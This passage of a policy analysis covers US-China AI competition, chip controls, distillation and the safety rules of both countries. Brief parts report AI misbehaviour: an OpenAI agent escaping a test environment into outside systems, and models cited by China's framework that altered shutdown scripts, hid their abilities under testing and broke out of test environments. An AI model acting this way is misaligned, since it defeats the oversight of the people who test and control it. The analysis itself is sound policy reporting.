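A company with few chips can train a good model but still be unable to serve many customers. Releasing the weights solves part of this problem, because users then run the model on their own hardware. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American chips, so Alibaba doesn't need to supply any. These models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, on servers in the United States (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

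Alibaba also earns nothing from it directly, since neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid any Chinese developer. The developers gain many users, and outsiders who test and improve their models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sees a second benefit in Chinese factories and logistics networks, where widely used models produce data for the next generation. It concluded that openness keeps China close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power (The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*).

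Scarce chips are unlikely to be the only reason for openness. Meta had already made open weights popular in 2023, though it had no shortage of chips, and a newcomer little known abroad has an obvious reason to give its product away. But the chairmen of two House committees call open release a deliberate state strategy. Their November 2026 report for the House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", as well as researchers at a state academy who want to combine cheap exports with lasting dependence. These quotations show that Beijing likes the practice, but companies may have opened their models first and won official backing afterwards.

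The chairmen compare the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone carriers bought despite warnings, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months, though that estimate covers a single model built into a larger system. The Huawei comparison overstates Beijing's leverage, because a Chinese ministry can stop a shipment of gallium but can't take back a model that DoorDash has already downloaded. The ministry could withhold the next version, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

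The report's security argument is stronger. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model with a few thousand dollars of computing. In September 2026, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. Around the end of that month, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

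Washington is responding partly by copying the strategy. In their first group of recommendations, the chairmen propose building an American alternative, because they found none that matched the Chinese models on price and performance. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). China's response to American chip controls may therefore lead the United States to release more powerful models openly, which almost nobody expected in 2022.

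### Copying by distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the other way to use fewer chips. The weaker model learns skills that its maker would otherwise have needed many costly experiments to develop. Developers often distil their own models, but the big American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs.

According to the chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Congress had been building this case since the spring. On April 16, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) presented distillation and smuggling as parts of one campaign. In written testimony for a hearing that day, Mahmood called the campaign state-backed. Two weeks later, the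 chairmen opened their joint inquiry over fears of unauthorized distillation (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)).

The practice is credible, but how much it has contributed to Chinese progress is much less certain. Part of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex, and no outsider has trained the same Chinese model with and without the American answers to compare the results. The House report also found that American firms help supply the training data for Chinese models, so some of the transfer is ordinary business.

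If distillation matters as much as the chairmen think, it weakens chip controls. Chinese developers have more reason to copy American models when chips are scarce, and they get something better to copy whenever an American company sells a strong model. Washington would then have to restrict access to the models as well as the chips, which would do some harm to the companies it wants to win.

### Drones and intelligent forces

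There is less evidence on the military side. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years. She said the reason was China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people.

Chinese plans for AI-enabled forces are older than Replicator. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards an "intelligentized" form, in which AI helps with command and targeting and directs uncrewed weapons. In October 2022 Xi told the party congress to speed up the development of uncrewed and intelligent combat forces. Replicator came ten months later, but Hicks presented it as an answer to the size of China's forces, not to Xi's speech or Chinese AI. In Richardson's terms, the United States was reacting to its rival's level of arms rather than its last move.

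China may also be reacting to the United States, since Chinese strategists had followed the Pentagon's 2014 plans to offset rivals' numbers with autonomy and other new technology. But no known Chinese program is a clear response to Replicator. China displayed many uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, days after Replicator's deadline, but the parade marked the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. By then the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands, which would have given China little to respond to.

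Supply chains connect this contest to the one over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed autonomous military systems among its reasons for the 2022 controls, and China's 2024 ban singled out American military users. In December 2025, the US government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones and their components, after police forces and farmers across the country had come to rely on the Chinese maker DJI.

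### Has chip denial slowed China?

Chip controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He adds that Huawei's latest chip still lags Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

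Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a fifth to more than half of the total. For 2025 alone the median is 480,000, three times the 2024 figure. If a Huawei chip is at most as powerful as an H100, smugglers probably supplied more than twice as much computing power that year as Huawei could make.

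Prices help explain why smuggling was profitable even while China could legally buy the H20, a chip weakened to comply with US export controls. Chinese buyers paid roughly $80,000 in H20s for the computing power of one H100. The largest alleged smuggling scheme moved $2.5 billion of servers equal to about 141,000 H100s, or some $18,000 per H100. Resale can double that price, but the smuggled chips would still cost less than half as much as H20s for the same computing power. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running models than its raw speed suggests.

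CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out the argument, made by critics in 2022, that the controls would also help Chinese chip designers. These designers needed more customers to improve their chips, but couldn't win them from Nvidia with worse chips. A ban on Nvidia's best chips would give them those customers. That seems to be happening, partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. But the United States also restricted chip-making tools, so Huawei can't fully supply its protected market.

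In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, the third in a series that began in 2014. Export controls probably made self-reliance more urgent, but China already wanted it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chips with solar cells. The Chinese company Naura leads its country's market in equipment for both, yet China has done far better in solar. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how hard chip-making equipment is to build, not to export controls. This suggests that supporters of the controls overstate how much they have weakened China's chip industry, and that critics overstate how much they have driven it to catch up.

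The effect of the controls on AI models is harder to see. In April 2026 Mahmood still put the lag of Chinese models at about seven months, the same as the average from 2023 to 2025. If chips were decisive, one might expect the lag to have grown as the controls tightened. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have caught up without them, or that smuggling and distillation hid their effect. Either could be true, and the lag alone isn't enough to tell. The controls seem to have slowed China's supply of chips considerably, but how much they slowed its models is unknown.

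The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese companies to get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling. Strict enforcement could cut off almost two fifths of the total. If Chinese models still fell no further behind, it would be hard to believe that a lack of chips holds them back very much. Licence applications could also show Washington how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total only to within a factor of ten, and missing data on rentals is one of the two main reasons.

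## How fear of falling behind shapes American safety rules

Washington restricts chip exports to slow China down. It can also protect the American lead by not slowing American companies, and Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that opponents of AI regulation constantly make this argument. They say that if a rule slows American developers and Chinese developers don't face it, China gains the time that the Americans lose. In the repeated game, adopting such a rule would mean cooperating with a rival that the United States expects to defect.

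### From the repeal to the fight over state laws

Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so the repeal can't have been a response to it. Three days later, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

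Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, shows in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* how companies adopted this language when the government asked for advice on the plan. Google welcomed the goal of "global AI dominance" and asked for a national law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly.

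Officials had set the goal, and companies cited it when making requests of them, so it is hard to tell who was persuading whom. The argument also predates the dispute over AI safety. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, prepared to tell senators that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Görgen (2026) notes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the July 2025 plan gave CAISI significant work despite its title, *Winning the Race*.

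Appeals to competition with China did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to keep the United States from losing the race to China, but the ban never became law. In December Trump issued an executive order that threatened states that passed AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. He cited national and economic security, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Yet by May 2026 the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek regulation at the state level, Semafor reports.

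### The order that Trump withdrew

In April 2026, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, strengthened the case for a federal rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government could approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

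David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He told Fox Business that Chinese models would be capable of advanced hacking within six months, so the government should harden American systems and leave American companies alone. His forecast was about right, since Z.ai's open model roughly matched Mythos Preview by September.

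Officials spent weeks negotiating a compromise. Under the draft that leaked to Gizmodo and others, most of the work fell to the government itself:

- Federal agencies would strengthen their own cyber defences and hire more specialists.
- The Treasury would run a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find and repair software flaws together.
- The National Security Agency would lead the classified hacking tests and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
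- Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help to choose.

Only the last item affected the companies' schedules, and it was voluntary. The drafters had also added a clause against using the order to create a compulsory licence.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. Between that night and Thursday morning, Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, each spoke to Trump. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

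Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing in practice, slow American releases and give China an edge. He also worried that a later administration would make the reviews compulsory. Trump repeated only the concern about America's lead over China to reporters.

The lobbying worked partly because officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff already favoured faster development, according to Semafor. But the industry was split. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order. Their support is a little puzzling if the dispute was about commercial advantage, because they had the strongest hacking models and would have faced the first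 reviews. Musk and Zuckerberg may have been thinking of their own next models, or of the licensing that Sacks feared.

News outlets also reported other explanations for the withdrawal. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico reported that too few chief executives could attend the ceremony.

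### What he signed twelve days later

On June 2 Trump signed nearly the same text, this time without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes. The signed version cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the other agencies must consult, probably because the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had been fighting over who should test models.

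Neither version names China, though both refer to American "global AI dominance". On social media, the White House also defended the order's limits without mentioning China, writing that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by contrast, concludes that opponents of regulation were still in charge. Since the major developers already shared their models with CAISI, the order might change little in practice. The two assessments are compatible because Cooksey compares the order with the May draft, while CSIS compares it with the licensing that officials had discussed in the spring.

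Others disagreed about how voluntary the order was. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as another way for officials to control AI development (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Lawyers at the firm Skadden warned clients that companies that stay out could find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). They also saw continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to promise safety tests before release, an approach quite similar to the one Trump adopted after more than a year of deregulation.

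### The accord and the bills

The rules tightened further in the second half of 2026, even though the American lead looked smaller after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. That month, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents.

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

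1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On December 3, his task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for its four main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

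Congress moved in the same direction, though more slowly. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act, the draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. In July the pair introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

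The three frontier bills of early December would go much further than the June order. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
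| SAFE AI Act (draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in AI.

### Would a review cost the lead?

Abiri calls the case for dropping safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his analysis it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

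1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Arriving first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of hurried deployment.

Abiri cites the Stanford AI Index against the first assumption. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment.

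These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because MMLU is another test that has become too easy to separate the best models. Chinese developers match each American model within months, but by then the Americans usually have a better one, so the United States can stay ahead for years.

Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental rules, which seem to have had only small effects on competitiveness. This is weak evidence about AI, which is very different from industries such as cars and chemicals. If Abiri is right, though, the name "Mutually Assured Deregulation" is misleading. Rules would not slow a country down, so it could adopt them whatever its rival did. Deregulation would then be an ordinary mistake rather than a trap in which each country is afraid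 to be the only one with rules.

Abiri's third objection is that a country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks and disinformation now, biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Whether those risks are justified depends largely on what a lead of a few months is worth. If it could decide a war or start a cycle of AI self-improvement that the rival never catches up with, delay is more dangerous when the lead is short, because any delay might erase it. If the lead only means better products for half a year, risking a catastrophe for it would be absurd.

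Pethokoukis (2026) makes a serious case for the opposing view in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*. He asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American developers a year or two behind. That would have alarmed many Americans, but the dispute in May was over a delay of at most 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, admit that even 90 days puts a company that takes part at a real disadvantage, since it releases its model later than one that doesn't.

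If the American lead is four to nine months, a 90-day wait equals between a third and three quarters of it, and a 30-day wait equals between a ninth and a quarter. On these figures, Sacks's objection to the draft was reasonable, but shortening the wait from 90 days to 30 addressed most of it.

But the calculation exaggerates the loss. It assumes that every company uses the full period and does nothing else with it, although a developer could run its own safety tests at the same time. It also treats a later release as slower research, but a lab can train its next model while the government examines the current one. If every model waits 90 days, each comes out 90 days later, but the delay need not grow from one model to the next. Chinese developers also can't train on the answers of a model that isn't available yet, so part of the delay is passed on to them. The real danger is that the lab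 loses revenue and customer feedback, which could slow later models too.

In Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren interprets the order's waiting period as an attempt to let defenders use the strongest models before attackers can. On that reading, the longest possible head start shrank by two thirds between May and June. Ferren doubts that even a well-run review would improve safety much, since many hospitals, schools and water plants struggle to patch flaws they already know about.

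Another objection is that the testers can't keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, all six could be under review at once, compared with two at a time under a 30-day window. But the testers would receive two new models a month in either case. Chilson's point is a reason to hire more testers or review fewer models, but it has little bearing on how long each review should last.

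Sheehan offers the most direct test of the claim that regulation makes a country lose its lead in AI. China has introduced more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since 2021, and for four years its companies have worked under the heaviest AI rules in the world. In 2023 some of them waited months for permission to release a chatbot, and others gave up on generative AI. Chinese companies then largely caught up with their American competitors.

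Sheehan does not think the rules caused this. He puts far more weight on researchers, money and computing power, and he thinks these also explain why American companies have since regained some of their advantage. China might have caught up sooner without the rules, and Beijing had softened the main one before it took effect. A country that is behind can also use a delay to study the leader's models, an option the leader doesn't have. Still, China's experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that a review of a few months would decide the race. It is much weaker evidence about a law that limited the speed of research itself, because Chinese labs could keep training models while they waited for clearance.

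### Cause or justification?

The June order gave mixed results when tested by itself for signs of a reaction to China. It helps to compare it with the steps before and after:

| Step | Effect | Reason given | Domestic causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Looser | American technological leadership | A new president hostile to his predecessor's rules |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 (failed) | Looser | The race with China | Companies wanted one set of rules |
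| Withdrawal of the draft, May 2026 | Looser | The lead over China | Lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation |
| Signed order, June 2026 | Tighter | National security risks of advanced AI | Alarm about Mythos Preview |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Tighter | Control of dangerous models | Incidents at American companies |

American officials mainly cited China or the American lead when they loosened rules, and dangers from the models when they tightened them. They tightened rules when China came closer with Kimi K3, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were adjusting the rules to the size of the lead. Trump also rejected an order on May 21 and accepted nearly the same one on June 2, although nothing known about China had changed in between.

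The administration's treatment of Anthropic, one of the strongest American developers, also suggests that it did not put the country's AI lead above everything else. In February the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the spring, according to press reports, the White House stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos Preview to more companies, though it gave OpenAI more freedom with a model of almost equal ability. Fear of falling behind China seems to have discouraged written rules more than case-by-case control by officials.

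The same fear can also support opposite policies. Ferren describes an administration divided over whether to compete with China by freeing American companies, by using their models for military advantage or by reducing the worst risks first. Bessent and Sacks both worried about foreign hackers, but only Bessent wanted reviews. Something besides China must explain that disagreement, plausibly Sacks's general opposition to federal AI regulation.

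China was therefore probably more a justification for American deregulation than a cause of it, but it may still have changed the result. Trump could hardly have told the public that he withdrew a security order because three wealthy men objected to it, and protecting the lead over China gave him a respectable reason. Sincere worry about delay also helps explain why the compromise shortened the review window and changed little else. Without a Chinese rival, the industry would still have asked for a shorter window, but officials who took the hacking threat seriously would have found it easier to refuse.

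Some safety rules got through because their supporters could appeal to national security as well. Mythos Preview made hacking by AI a problem for banks and intelligence agencies, which have more influence over a Republican White House than AI safety researchers do. The public was also on their side. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing in May, and a poll of Republican voters found 79 percent in favour of government tests before release. (The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, but CSIS describes other polls that point the same way.)

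The rules that passed also require little change from the companies. Most leading developers already let the government test their models, and an audit doesn't stop a company from training its next model. The argument that regulation would help China catch up applies more directly to the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a limit of this kind, in a different form. Such a limit could directly reduce the American lead unless China slowed down too.

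## China's safety rules and its answer to American calls to slow down

If American companies had to slow down, a Chinese slowdown would help the United States keep more of its lead. Several American executives proposed something like this in September 2026, and Beijing turned them down. Two days after the proposal, though, a Chinese government committee published its own warning that AI might escape human control. Beijing takes some of the same risks seriously, but many of its reasons for regulating AI have little to do with the United States.

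### What a developer has to do

Take a start-up in Hangzhou that has built a chatbot. It needed nobody's approval to train the model, and it needs none if only its own staff use it. To offer the chatbot to the Chinese public, it goes through four steps:

1. It enters its algorithm in a register that the Cyberspace Administration of China has kept since 2022, with a description of what the algorithm does and an assessment of its risks.
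2. It tests the model against a technical standard and writes a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff followed when they annotated training data. Officials try out the model themselves, and the file then goes to Beijing.
4. It labels what the model produces. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry a notice that users can see and a hidden mark in the file's metadata.

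Under the 2024 version of the standard for the second step, the start-up checks at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts 1,000 of them to the chatbot, which passes if 90 percent of its answers are acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a start-up can't pass by building a chatbot that won't talk about China at all.

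The questions cover 31 risks, starting with threats to "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. The list does not include loss of control. The system checks what a chatbot tells the public, and a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally would not have to register it.

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observes in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing's focus shifted in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. The courts are moving the same way. Under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, AI software providers are liable for harm only if they were at fault, but in its commentary the court expects more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China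 AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that robots face a stricter standard.

### Looser when behind, stricter when confident

The algorithm register came out of a campaign against big internet companies that Beijing began in late 2020, when the economy was strong and no foreign rival seemed to be pulling far ahead in AI. But by April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for five months, Chinese companies had nothing as good, the economy was recovering badly from the pandemic, and Washington had cut off China's access to the best chips. That month the regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that their training data and their chatbots' answers were accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that the public can't use.

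A general AI law followed a similar path. It was on the State Council's legislative plan in 2023 and 2024 but was gone by 2025. Officials returned to the idea after Chinese models came within months of the American ones. A senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. In November the planning ministry said it would speed up the legislation itself.

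Beijing seems to loosen its rules when it considers China's economy weak and its technology behind, and to tighten them when it is confident. This pattern rests on two or three policy shifts. In 2023 the weak economy, the shock of ChatGPT and the chip controls coincided, so nobody can say how much each contributed. By 2026 the models had also become more dangerous, which is reason enough for stricter rules.

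If the pattern is real, American chip controls that left Chinese developers far behind would also give Beijing a reason to relax its safety rules. An American move on capabilities would then lead to weaker Chinese safety rules, even if no Chinese official thought of it as retaliation.

### The additions of 2026

Chinese authorities took at least seven steps on AI between April and November:

| Date | Step | Main content |
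|---|---|---|
| April | Trial measures from ten government departments | China's first rules specifically on ethics reviews for AI |
| May | Guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
| September 14 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | New material on agents, AI-assisted hacking and self-improving AI |
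| October 9 | Guidelines from the Party leadership and the State Council | AI in every industry, with systems for monitoring, warnings and emergencies |
| October 23 | State Council guidelines on jobs | 18 tasks, including early warning of job losses |
| November 3 | Plans announced by the planning ministry | Safety standards for the whole life of a model; disclosure of incidents |
| November 24 | Report by the market regulator on its standards work | 78 international AI standards developed under Chinese leadership |

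The September framework goes furthest on extreme risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The first version, from 2024, already described a future AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now cites industry reports of such behaviour: models have altered a shutdown script to keep working, played down their abilities once they noticed a test, and broken out of a test environment into real systems. The committee also sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself, and says AI might progress faster than people can foresee and control.

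Even so, the committee did not propose a slower pace. Its principles put innovation first and recommend regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties.

The committee also lists export controls as a safety risk, because "individual countries" could cut off China's supply of chips and software. This fits the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security and also covers a power plant losing its supplier, though it may look like propaganda to an American reader. American and Chinese officials who agree to discuss AI *anquan* may therefore have different risks in mind.

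Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published such a list on September 13 in the internet regulator's magazine. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-written rumours to turn people against the system. Hacking came second, and he said two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked the start of a phase in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale. Leaked secrets came third, partly because Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign chatbots. The other three risks were foreign technology controls, damage to social order, and AI in war, and the list had no separate heading for loss of control.

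The October 9 document is mainly about economic development, and it repeats the leadership's position on AI safety without changing it. Readers could easily miss this emphasis in China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026), an English summary that covers the document's safety systems before industry. The official title, given in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), uses Xi Jinping's term for growth through advanced technology. Four of the five sentences in the passage on AI, which Yicai's *全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reprints, are about spreading AI through the economy or improving the technology. The fifth calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, in nearly the same words that Xi used to the Politburo in April 2025. Repeating the position still matters because Chinese ministries look to such texts for direction.

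The November announcements are also more modest than they seem. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning ministry, promised standards that cover data, computing power and algorithms from development to use, but the ministry hasn't issued them yet. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also promised transition periods to reduce companies' compliance costs, and a separate sandbox for each industry. In return, developers are to disclose risks, incidents and flaws. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) shows that 49 of the 78 standards are for particular uses such as smart cities and factories, and only some of the other 29 deal with security and trustworthiness. The more relevant item is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and poisoned training data, which China drew up with several other countries.

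### "A Cold War playbook"

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the leading labs to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making tools from China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (see Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

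Beijing responded mainly to the first part. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not deny that the risks exist, but he warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and said that all sides should develop AI together (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

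A few days before the essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that Washington wanted a monopoly, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Behind the rhetoric is a fear that a slowdown would freeze the American lead. Whether it would depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the best American model has 100 points on some scale, the best Chinese one has 90, and both countries normally gain 20 points a year. China is then six months behind. A year later, things would stand like this:

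| | United States | China | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 120 | 110 | 6 months |
| Both go at half speed | 110 | 100 | 12 months |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | 110 | 110 | None |
| Both stop at 105 points | 105 | 105 | None |

A common speed limit keeps the gap in ability the same but doubles the time China needs to close it. A common ceiling lets China close the gap, because the United States reaches the ceiling first and has to wait, though in practice China would catch up more slowly with fewer new American ideas to copy. Chinese analysts therefore have good reason to distrust a speed limit, but by the same reasoning they should favor a ceiling.

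Chip controls make the speed limit worse for China, because the United States could add far more computing power while the limit lasted and would have a bigger advantage when it ended. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while restricting China's computing power, and nobody in the September debate had a good answer.

Chinese commentators also question the motives of the US executives calling for a slowdown. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong says that the front-runners want to turn a brief technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper points out that Anthropic was about to go public and had not slowed its own work. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that audits and safety tests cost big companies little but newcomers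 a lot.

Liu's point is somewhat persuasive, but it applies to small American companies as much as to Chinese ones. The complaint that Anthropic kept going is weaker, because in a stag hunt even a company that sincerely wants to slow down may refuse to do so alone. Yicai reported in a headline that OpenAI postponed a new model for safety reasons at the end of September, so the companies were doing more than talking.

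The Global Times also quoted David Sacks, who had called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture". In May, Sacks had opposed Trump's draft order partly because it might give China an edge. Opponents of a slowdown in both countries can make the same argument, that slowing down would help the other side.

The proposal to slow down came from American companies, and Trump dismissed it as quickly as Beijing did, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It is therefore a little misleading to say that China rejected an American offer, since the US government was not willing to slow down either.

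### Human control without a slower pace

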